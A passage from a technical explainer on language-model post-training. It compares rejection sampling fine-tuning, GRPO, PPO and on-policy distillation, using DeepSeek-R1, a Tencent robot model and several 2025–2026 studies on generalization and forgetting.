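The initial supervised fine-tuning improved instruction following. The resulting model scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval and 19 points lower on AIME, which Guo and colleagues describe as a partial loss of reasoning caused by the small dataset. But this model was fine-tuned from the base model, which had scored 15.6% on AIME, rather than from R1-Zero. Compared with the base model, fine-tuning on a few thousand filtered examples produced most of R1-Zero's gain with a tiny fraction of the compute, although R1-Zero had to be trained first to write those examples.

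Stage 2 recovered most of the lost reasoning and hardly changed the IFEval score. Stage 3 kept that reasoning in a model whose weights had never been trained with reinforcement learning. Its AIME 2024 score was four points higher, which is about one more of the 30 problems solved. The researchers added new software engineering examples and the filtering at the same time, and the large gain in code editing probably comes from the examples. The final round improved chat the most, adding 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.

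R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on some benchmarks, by four points on GPQA Diamond and nine points on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition. Making the reasoning readable may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | 69% |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | 3% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 28% |
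| Total | 147,000 | 100% |

At $2 per GPU hour, the total is $294,000, excluding pretraining and earlier experiments on a smaller model. More than two-thirds of that went to R1-Zero, which contributed to R1 mainly by supplying samples for its initial supervised fine-tuning. Sampling and filtering cost much less than training R1-Zero.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, using SFT alone. Guo and colleagues report that these models reasoned better than the versions Qwen's and Llama's own developers had fine-tuned.

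### Pipelines in 2026

A Tencent model for robots repeats much of this pattern. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report by Tencent teams and the Futian Laboratory, describes a model that takes in images and text and decides, for example, where a robot should grip an object or which way it should turn. It has about 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. After pretraining, its developers proceeded as follows:

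1. They ran SFT on a broad mixture of tasks. This included a few tens of thousands of long reasoning examples, meant to teach the format of reasoning and not its content.
2. They used GRPO with rewards that a program computes, for instance by comparing the model's coordinates with the right ones.
3. They filtered the resulting model's answers and trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on them.
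4. They trained further policies with reinforcement learning, each specialised for certain rewards, and fused them into the model they released.

Robot tasks mix yes-or-no answers with distances and paths, and GRPO's division by each group's own standard deviation made the rewards of different tasks hard to compare. The Tencent researchers divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. They also left out groups in which every answer earned the same reward, and clipped the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.35, which allows more room for increases than decreases.

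| Model | SFT | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | First | No | Second | Last, with PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Small start | About 600,000 examples | No | GRPO, before and after the filtering |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 (2026) | Broad start | Yes, from the pretrained model | No | GRPO, before and after the filtering |

Filtering is also common where reinforcement learning is slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt takes so long, and named rejection sampling as one way to improve later versions. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call rejection sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. In this method, a stronger model attempts programming tasks, a program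 tests the results, and a weaker model learns from the successful attempts.

Rejection sampling discards many attempts on hard tasks. In the dataset the researchers used, 61% of about 25,000 attempts had failed, although most steps in a failed attempt are sound. They had Claude Sonnet 4 mark the harmful steps, then trained on the failed attempts too, leaving those steps in the text but out of the loss. The student model therefore learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how many real software issues it could fix in SWE-bench Verified.

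| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| The 5,000 successful attempts only | 30.9% |
| All 10,000, with harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| All 10,000, with harmful steps masked in both kinds | 29.4% |

Ordinary filtering gained 2.4 points with half the data, and masking gained another 1.3. The second gain is small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points. Compared with human labels, Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not. These errors may explain why masking steps in the successful attempts made the results worse. The tests had already shown that those attempts worked, so a wrong mark could only remove good data.

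Developers of leading models still use DPO too, but closed laboratories do not publish full recipes, so the order and size of their training stages remain largely unknown. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. They called training data and recipes both the most important and the least transparent part of post-training.

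### On-policy distillation

By 2026 several developers were training specialist models and then training one final model to match them. They could do this with SFT on the specialists' answers, much as DeepSeek trained its small models on R1's answers. The final model then learns only from text that better models wrote, which brings back behaviour cloning's problem of compounding errors.

On-policy distillation changes who writes the text. The student answers the prompt, and the teacher reads the student's answer and gives its own probability for each token. Each token then gets the grade

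log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the answer so far. Training makes tokens with high grades more likely and those with low grades less likely. The average total grade is −KL(π ‖ π_teacher), so the student does best when it matches the teacher exactly. This is the RLHF objective with no reward and with the teacher as the reference model.

Suppose the student gives the toy answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The student's grade is −1.39 for writing A, −0.41 for B, 0.41 for C and 1.39 for D. The average grade, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.46, and it rises to zero as those probabilities approach the teacher's. Anthropic's context distillation also matched one model's probabilities to another's, but on text that neither model had written for the purpose.

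The grades also carry more information than a program's verdict. An answer of 5,000 tokens, about the average length in DeepSeek's SFT data, gets a single reward in RLVR but 5,000 grades in on-policy distillation. Those grades can show where the reasoning went wrong, so even an answer that a filter would throw away is useful.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes using DAgger, an older method related to on-policy distillation, to train the model to find its way through a building. The developers first collected demonstrations from a program that always takes the shortest path, so the demonstrations contained no wrong turns. They then let the partly trained model steer some of the time and had the program supply the right next moves from every place the model reached. The model always steered at the start of a route, and the program's chance of taking over rose to one-half by the point where the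 shortest route would have ended. The training data therefore included the right moves to make after the model's own mistakes. The program gave only these moves, whereas a teacher in on-policy distillation gives a probability for every token.

The student can't learn much from the teacher about answers the student never generates, which is one reason to run SFT first, as in Constitutional AI. The teacher may also grade badly when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would generate. Finally, the method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which developers can get from their own models but often not from a competitor's.

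## Filtered fine-tuning against reinforcement learning on the same data

DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's robot model each went through both rejection sampling fine-tuning (filtering, for short) and reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether one method could replace the other. The two methods are similar when a program checks the answers, but filtering discards the wrong answers, while reinforcement learning trains on them too.

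### One formula, two sets of weights

PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods. On answers freshly drawn from the model, they change it in the direction

average of w(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ again marks the direction of fastest increase and w is the weight the method gives the answer. Filtering follows the same formula if the model writes new answers before every update, with w = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For this reason *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats RAFT, the filtering method of 2023, as a variant of Reinforce, the simplest policy-gradient method. When Jiang and colleagues wrote SFT on demonstrations as reinforcement learning, they had to divide the reward by the answer's probability. Fresh samples don't need this correction, because the model itself drew them.

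GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the weights in the first row.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Filtering, correct | Filtering, wrong | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
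| 7 | 1 | 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | None | 0 | None |
| 0 | None | 0 | None | 0 |

Filtering still makes wrong answers less likely, because probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose a program accepts the toy answers C and D and rejects A and B. The policy is again four adjustable numbers, and the model draws A, B, C and D in exact proportion to their probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Filtering moves the four numbers by −0.12, −0.09, +0.14 and +0.07 times the step size. Subtracting the average reward of 0.3 first, as GRPO does, gives the same four values, and dividing by the standard deviation only makes the step larger.

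For a single prompt and a very large sample, the two methods therefore push the model in the same direction. In practice the groups are small, the methods weight prompts differently, and developers often make several updates on the same answers. One consequence, shown in the third row, is that when all eight answers are correct, GRPO does nothing, but filtering trains on all eight. The updates from filtering would cancel out over many such groups, but in any one group they favour whatever wording happened to come up, so the next samples will resemble it a little more.

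### A close result on 860,000 maths problems

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on a set of about 860,000 maths problems with known answers. In each round they took 1,024 problems, sampled four answers to each from the current model and trained it on those answers. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT so that it can make several updates on one batch. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks.

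| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterated DPO | 48.8 | Not reported |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce, with rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models, even though it trained only on correct answers. Two of the researchers, Wei Xiong and Hanze Dong, had earlier introduced RAFT, but they say they tuned every method fully.

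RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds and fell behind. Its entropy had dropped quickly, and Xiong and colleagues argue that a model whose answers vary little has few new solutions to learn from. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, entropy fell less and RAFT++ performed better late in training.

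They also looked into why GRPO beat plain Reinforce. Leaving out problems on which every answer was wrong brought the largest gain, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little. With rewards of 1 and −1, training on an all-wrong problem lowers the probability of every sampled answer without indicating a better one. But the evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group's average reward also gives all-wrong problems zero weight, and the version of Reinforce that did only this was no better than the original.

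### A wide gap on 100 prompts

In *Is It RL or Data?*, an October preprint, Chaudhry (2026) reached a different result with far fewer prompts. The problems are synthetic, and one might ask the model to keep the even numbers in a range, square them and report the median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 100 easy problems, on 100 of mixed difficulty, or on a curated set of 73 from the mixed set that the base model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

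For filtering, the base model generated 192 answers to each problem in a single round, and Chaudhry ran SFT on all the correct ones for several passes. GRPO drew new answers at each of its 300 steps. On the first two sets, each method used 19,200 samples. Chaudhry searched 27 combinations of settings and data for filtering, but used a published recipe with no search for GRPO. The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three training runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

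| Training problems | Filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 curated | 66.9% | 77.8% |

GRPO led filtered fine-tuning by 10.9 points on the curated problems. Its answers were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure. Even if every cut-off answer from filtered fine-tuning were counted as right and every one from GRPO as wrong, GRPO would lead by 7.8 points. Rewarding random answers reduced GRPO's score to 47.7%, and rewarding only the answer format gave 63.7%, so the gain depended on checking correctness.

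Chaudhry then ran filtering in three rounds, resampling from the current model each time. This raised its score to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The figure is uncertain, because testing the same model on a different machine could move its score by up to 2.3 points. The three-round version also took more training steps.

Chaudhry tested one small model on one synthetic task, with three runs per method, and updated only a small set of added weights. Chaudhry drew no conclusion about harder problems outside the training range because too many of GRPO's answers were cut off. Filtering never clearly beat the base model on the main measure, so GRPO's lead over filtering is about as large as its gain over the base model, and the form of filtering tested may have been a weak one.

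The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Xiong and colleagues resampled from the current model in every round and had a nearly endless supply of problems. Chaudhry's main filtering run trained repeatedly on one fixed set of answers to at most 100 problems. Easy problems also dominated that set, because the base model solves them most often. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers. GRPO gained most on hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29%, the filtered models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%.

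Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers kept per problem might narrow the gap. Nobody has tested such a limit here, or filtering that resamples at every step, so the preprint doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues. It shows that answers drawn once from the base model were not enough on this task.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

GRPO made Chaudhry's model more reliable but did not increase the number of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts. Of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98% and the GRPO models solved 96% to 97%.

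Researchers call this measure pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Training that raises p from 5% to 80% greatly helps a user who asks once, but it raises pass@64 only from 96% to almost 100%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study, Limit-of-RLVR, that found the same pattern. Training with verifiable rewards often improved single-attempt accuracy but left pass@k at large k unchanged or lower. This is probably because a model has no successful answer to learn from on problems it never solves, which applies to filtering as much as to GRPO. The curriculum paper argues that a suitable sequence of problems can still take a model past this limit.

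*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning adds abilities, by improving the small steps that make up long solutions. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution takes ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole solution works about once in 1,000 attempts, so even 64 attempts would usually all fail. If practice on simpler problems raises each step's success rate to 95%, the whole solution works about 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one is partly a matter of definition.

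Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied this question with a task whose solution methods they controlled. They used arithmetic modulo 11 with the numbers renamed, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Half the problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and half gave the result and asked for the starting number. They used SFT to train three versions of the model, one to work forwards, one to work backwards and one to do either at random. All three solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. They then trained each version with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps.

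| Methods taught in SFT | Accuracy on longer problems after GRPO |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 50% |
| Both | At least 95% |

The model that could already use both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem. The others improved at the one method they had but never learned the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in training, although the model learned to carry out familiar methods over more steps. The model is small and the task is artificial, but the design rules out the possibility that a base model solved a problem by a lucky guess, which pass@k can't do.

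SFT on someone else's answers doesn't have this limit. As *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out, demonstrations can introduce ways of solving a problem that the model wouldn't reliably produce itself. This gives SFT an advantage over both GRPO and filtering the model's own samples.

### Generalization to changed rules

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, which tested models on two tasks whose rules changed after training. In one, the model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model navigates a city, using compass directions in training and commands such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time.

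The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The scores below are the share of card problems solved and the share of correct navigation steps under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
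| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT made every score worse, while PPO improved them all, though by only three or four points in the card game. The PPO model could also revise its answer after feedback from the checking program. In one test on the card game, the gain on the changed rule was 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one. Part of the apparent effect of reinforcement learning may therefore come from practice at correcting mistakes.

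PPO also depended on SFT. Without SFT, the base model rambled so much that the program could not extract an answer to reward, and every run failed. After too much SFT, PPO could no longer restore performance on the changed rules.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's failure to training with a single fixed prompt. If the instructions never change, a model can lower its loss without reading them. A navigation score of 1.3% fits this explanation, since a model that kept answering "north" would get almost every step wrong. In the paper's own experiments, varied prompts let SFT adapt to new instructions, and worked-out reasoning in the examples helped it with harder problems. With both, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the tasks tested, which also included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

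*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) adds theoretical support. It proves, for a very simple model, that reinforcement learning generalizes to any new mixture of problems, and that SFT does too if its examples cover the necessary solution methods often enough. The slogan "SFT memorizes" is therefore too strong. Chu and colleagues showed that SFT on narrow examples can do serious harm, but better examples seem to prevent much of it. Their study also compared PPO with ordinary SFT, not with filtered fine-tuning, which trains on the model's own answers.

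### Forgetting

Training on a new task can also damage old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks such as HellaSwag. They ran dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO, without a KL penalty, and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was maths. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

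How much the model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. In a small experiment with images of digits, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. For the language models, it explained 71%. The size of the change in the model's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

Among all policies that give only correct answers, the one closest to the starting model keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Filtering trains the model toward that policy. If C and D are the correct toy answers, the policy gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and its distance from the starting model is log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. Training on answers from a labeler who always writes D moves the model 2.30 nats away, although that policy is also right every time. Shenfeld and colleagues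 prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training also ends at the closest correct policy.

Two of their tests suggest that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm. In the digits experiment, they calculated which correct labels would change the model least and ran SFT on those, and the model forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the other test, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. DeepSeek used this kind of SFT in the third stage of R1's training.

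The researchers don't know why a larger shift on one task hurts performance on others, and they tested only small and medium-sized models. They also didn't test methods that sample from the model but refresh the samples only occasionally, which is how most rejection sampling works in practice, including Llama 2-Chat's.

### Fresh samples, failures and the choice of prompts

Three differences between GRPO and one-off filtering could explain GRPO's advantage, and the evidence for each varies in strength.

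**Fresh samples** have the best support. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO, filtering with fresh samples, ordinary SFT, and SimPO, the DPO variant, with wrong answers from another model. The first two forgot less than the last two, so learning from wrong answers made no visible difference. They reject the view of Lai and colleagues (2025) that negative examples make reinforcement learning resistant to forgetting. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar test aimed at shortening answers, with a filter that kept correct answers below a length limit. With constant resampling, answers quickly became shorter and accuracy held. When the same filter was applied to a fixed set of answers, length fell only modestly and accuracy dropped substantially.

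It is less clear how fresh the samples need to be. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* that self-training of language models works even with infrequent resampling, which existing theory did not explain well. The answer may also depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge computer code. RAFT, with fresh samples, beat SFT on a fixed set of correct responses by 13.6 points for the smallest model and 8.6 points for the largest.

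Learning from failures seems to matter most for keeping answers varied. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training only on successes quickly reduced entropy and shortened the answers. Training only on failures kept entropy high and gave better results on new problems, although the training reward rose more slowly. Both approaches eventually damaged the model's reasoning. These results agree with the late slowdown of RAFT++. *Aletheia* also found that a version of GRPO with only partly fresh samples beat fully fresh RAFT at every size, and attributes this to GRPO's use of failures. Training on failures can therefore improve performance on the new task even if it does little to prevent forgetting.

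The results for **the choice of prompts** conflict. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed problems, the share of groups that GRPO ignored because all the answers agreed grew from about 27% early in training to between 61% and 70% at the end. GRPO therefore keeps shifting training toward problems that the current model sometimes solves. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that this selection explains why reinforcement learning generalizes better in models that handle images, and Chaudhry reports that SFT on data selected by difficulty could beat GRPO there. But in Chaudhry's own test, filtering did 2.7 points worse on curated problems than on the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would recover most of GRPO's lead over filtering. The problems were selected only once, with the base model, so the selection went out of date as the model improved, and the easier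 problems still supplied most of the answers.

No experiment has separated all three on one task. Chaudhry's three rounds of resampling account for about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. The rest could come from training on failures, resampling 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate, or GRPO's larger number of samples on the curated set.

### From checkable answers to human preferences

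A reward model gives each answer a graded score, while a checking program only passes or fails it. Filtering discards decent answers along with bad ones, whereas GRPO uses every score, so we might expect filtering to be at a greater disadvantage with a reward model than with a checking program.

GRPO also has a problem with graded rewards. It divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 produce the same weights as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Small differences between a reward model's scores may be noise, whereas the difference is usually real when a program marks some answers right and others wrong. And because a reward model almost never gives four answers identical scores, GRPO no longer skips prompts from which the model can learn nothing.

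The value of fresh samples probably carries over. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's comparisons, resampling closed about three-fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. But developers who use human preferences also have to keep collecting new comparisons, as Anthropic did in 2022.

Findings about the role of failures are harder to transfer between algorithms. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that lowering the probability of rejected answers eventually helped determine where DPO's training ended up, whereas in PPO it mainly kept the model trying alternatives. We therefore can't use an experiment on GRPO's failures to predict how much DPO gains from its rejected answers.

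There is little direct evidence comparing the two methods. In WebGPT, best-of-64 sampling did better than PPO, but it selected answers at inference time and involved no fine-tuning on them. Dong and colleagues used a reward model to compare RAFT with PPO, but their setup put PPO at a disadvantage.

Using a reward model most affects the argument about forgetting. When many answers are equally correct, reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it can keep the ones the model was already most likely to give. But if a reward model scores D above C, continued training without a KL penalty moves the model toward answering only D, which is 2.30 nats from the starting model. Fine-tuning on answers from a labeler who always writes D would move it equally far.
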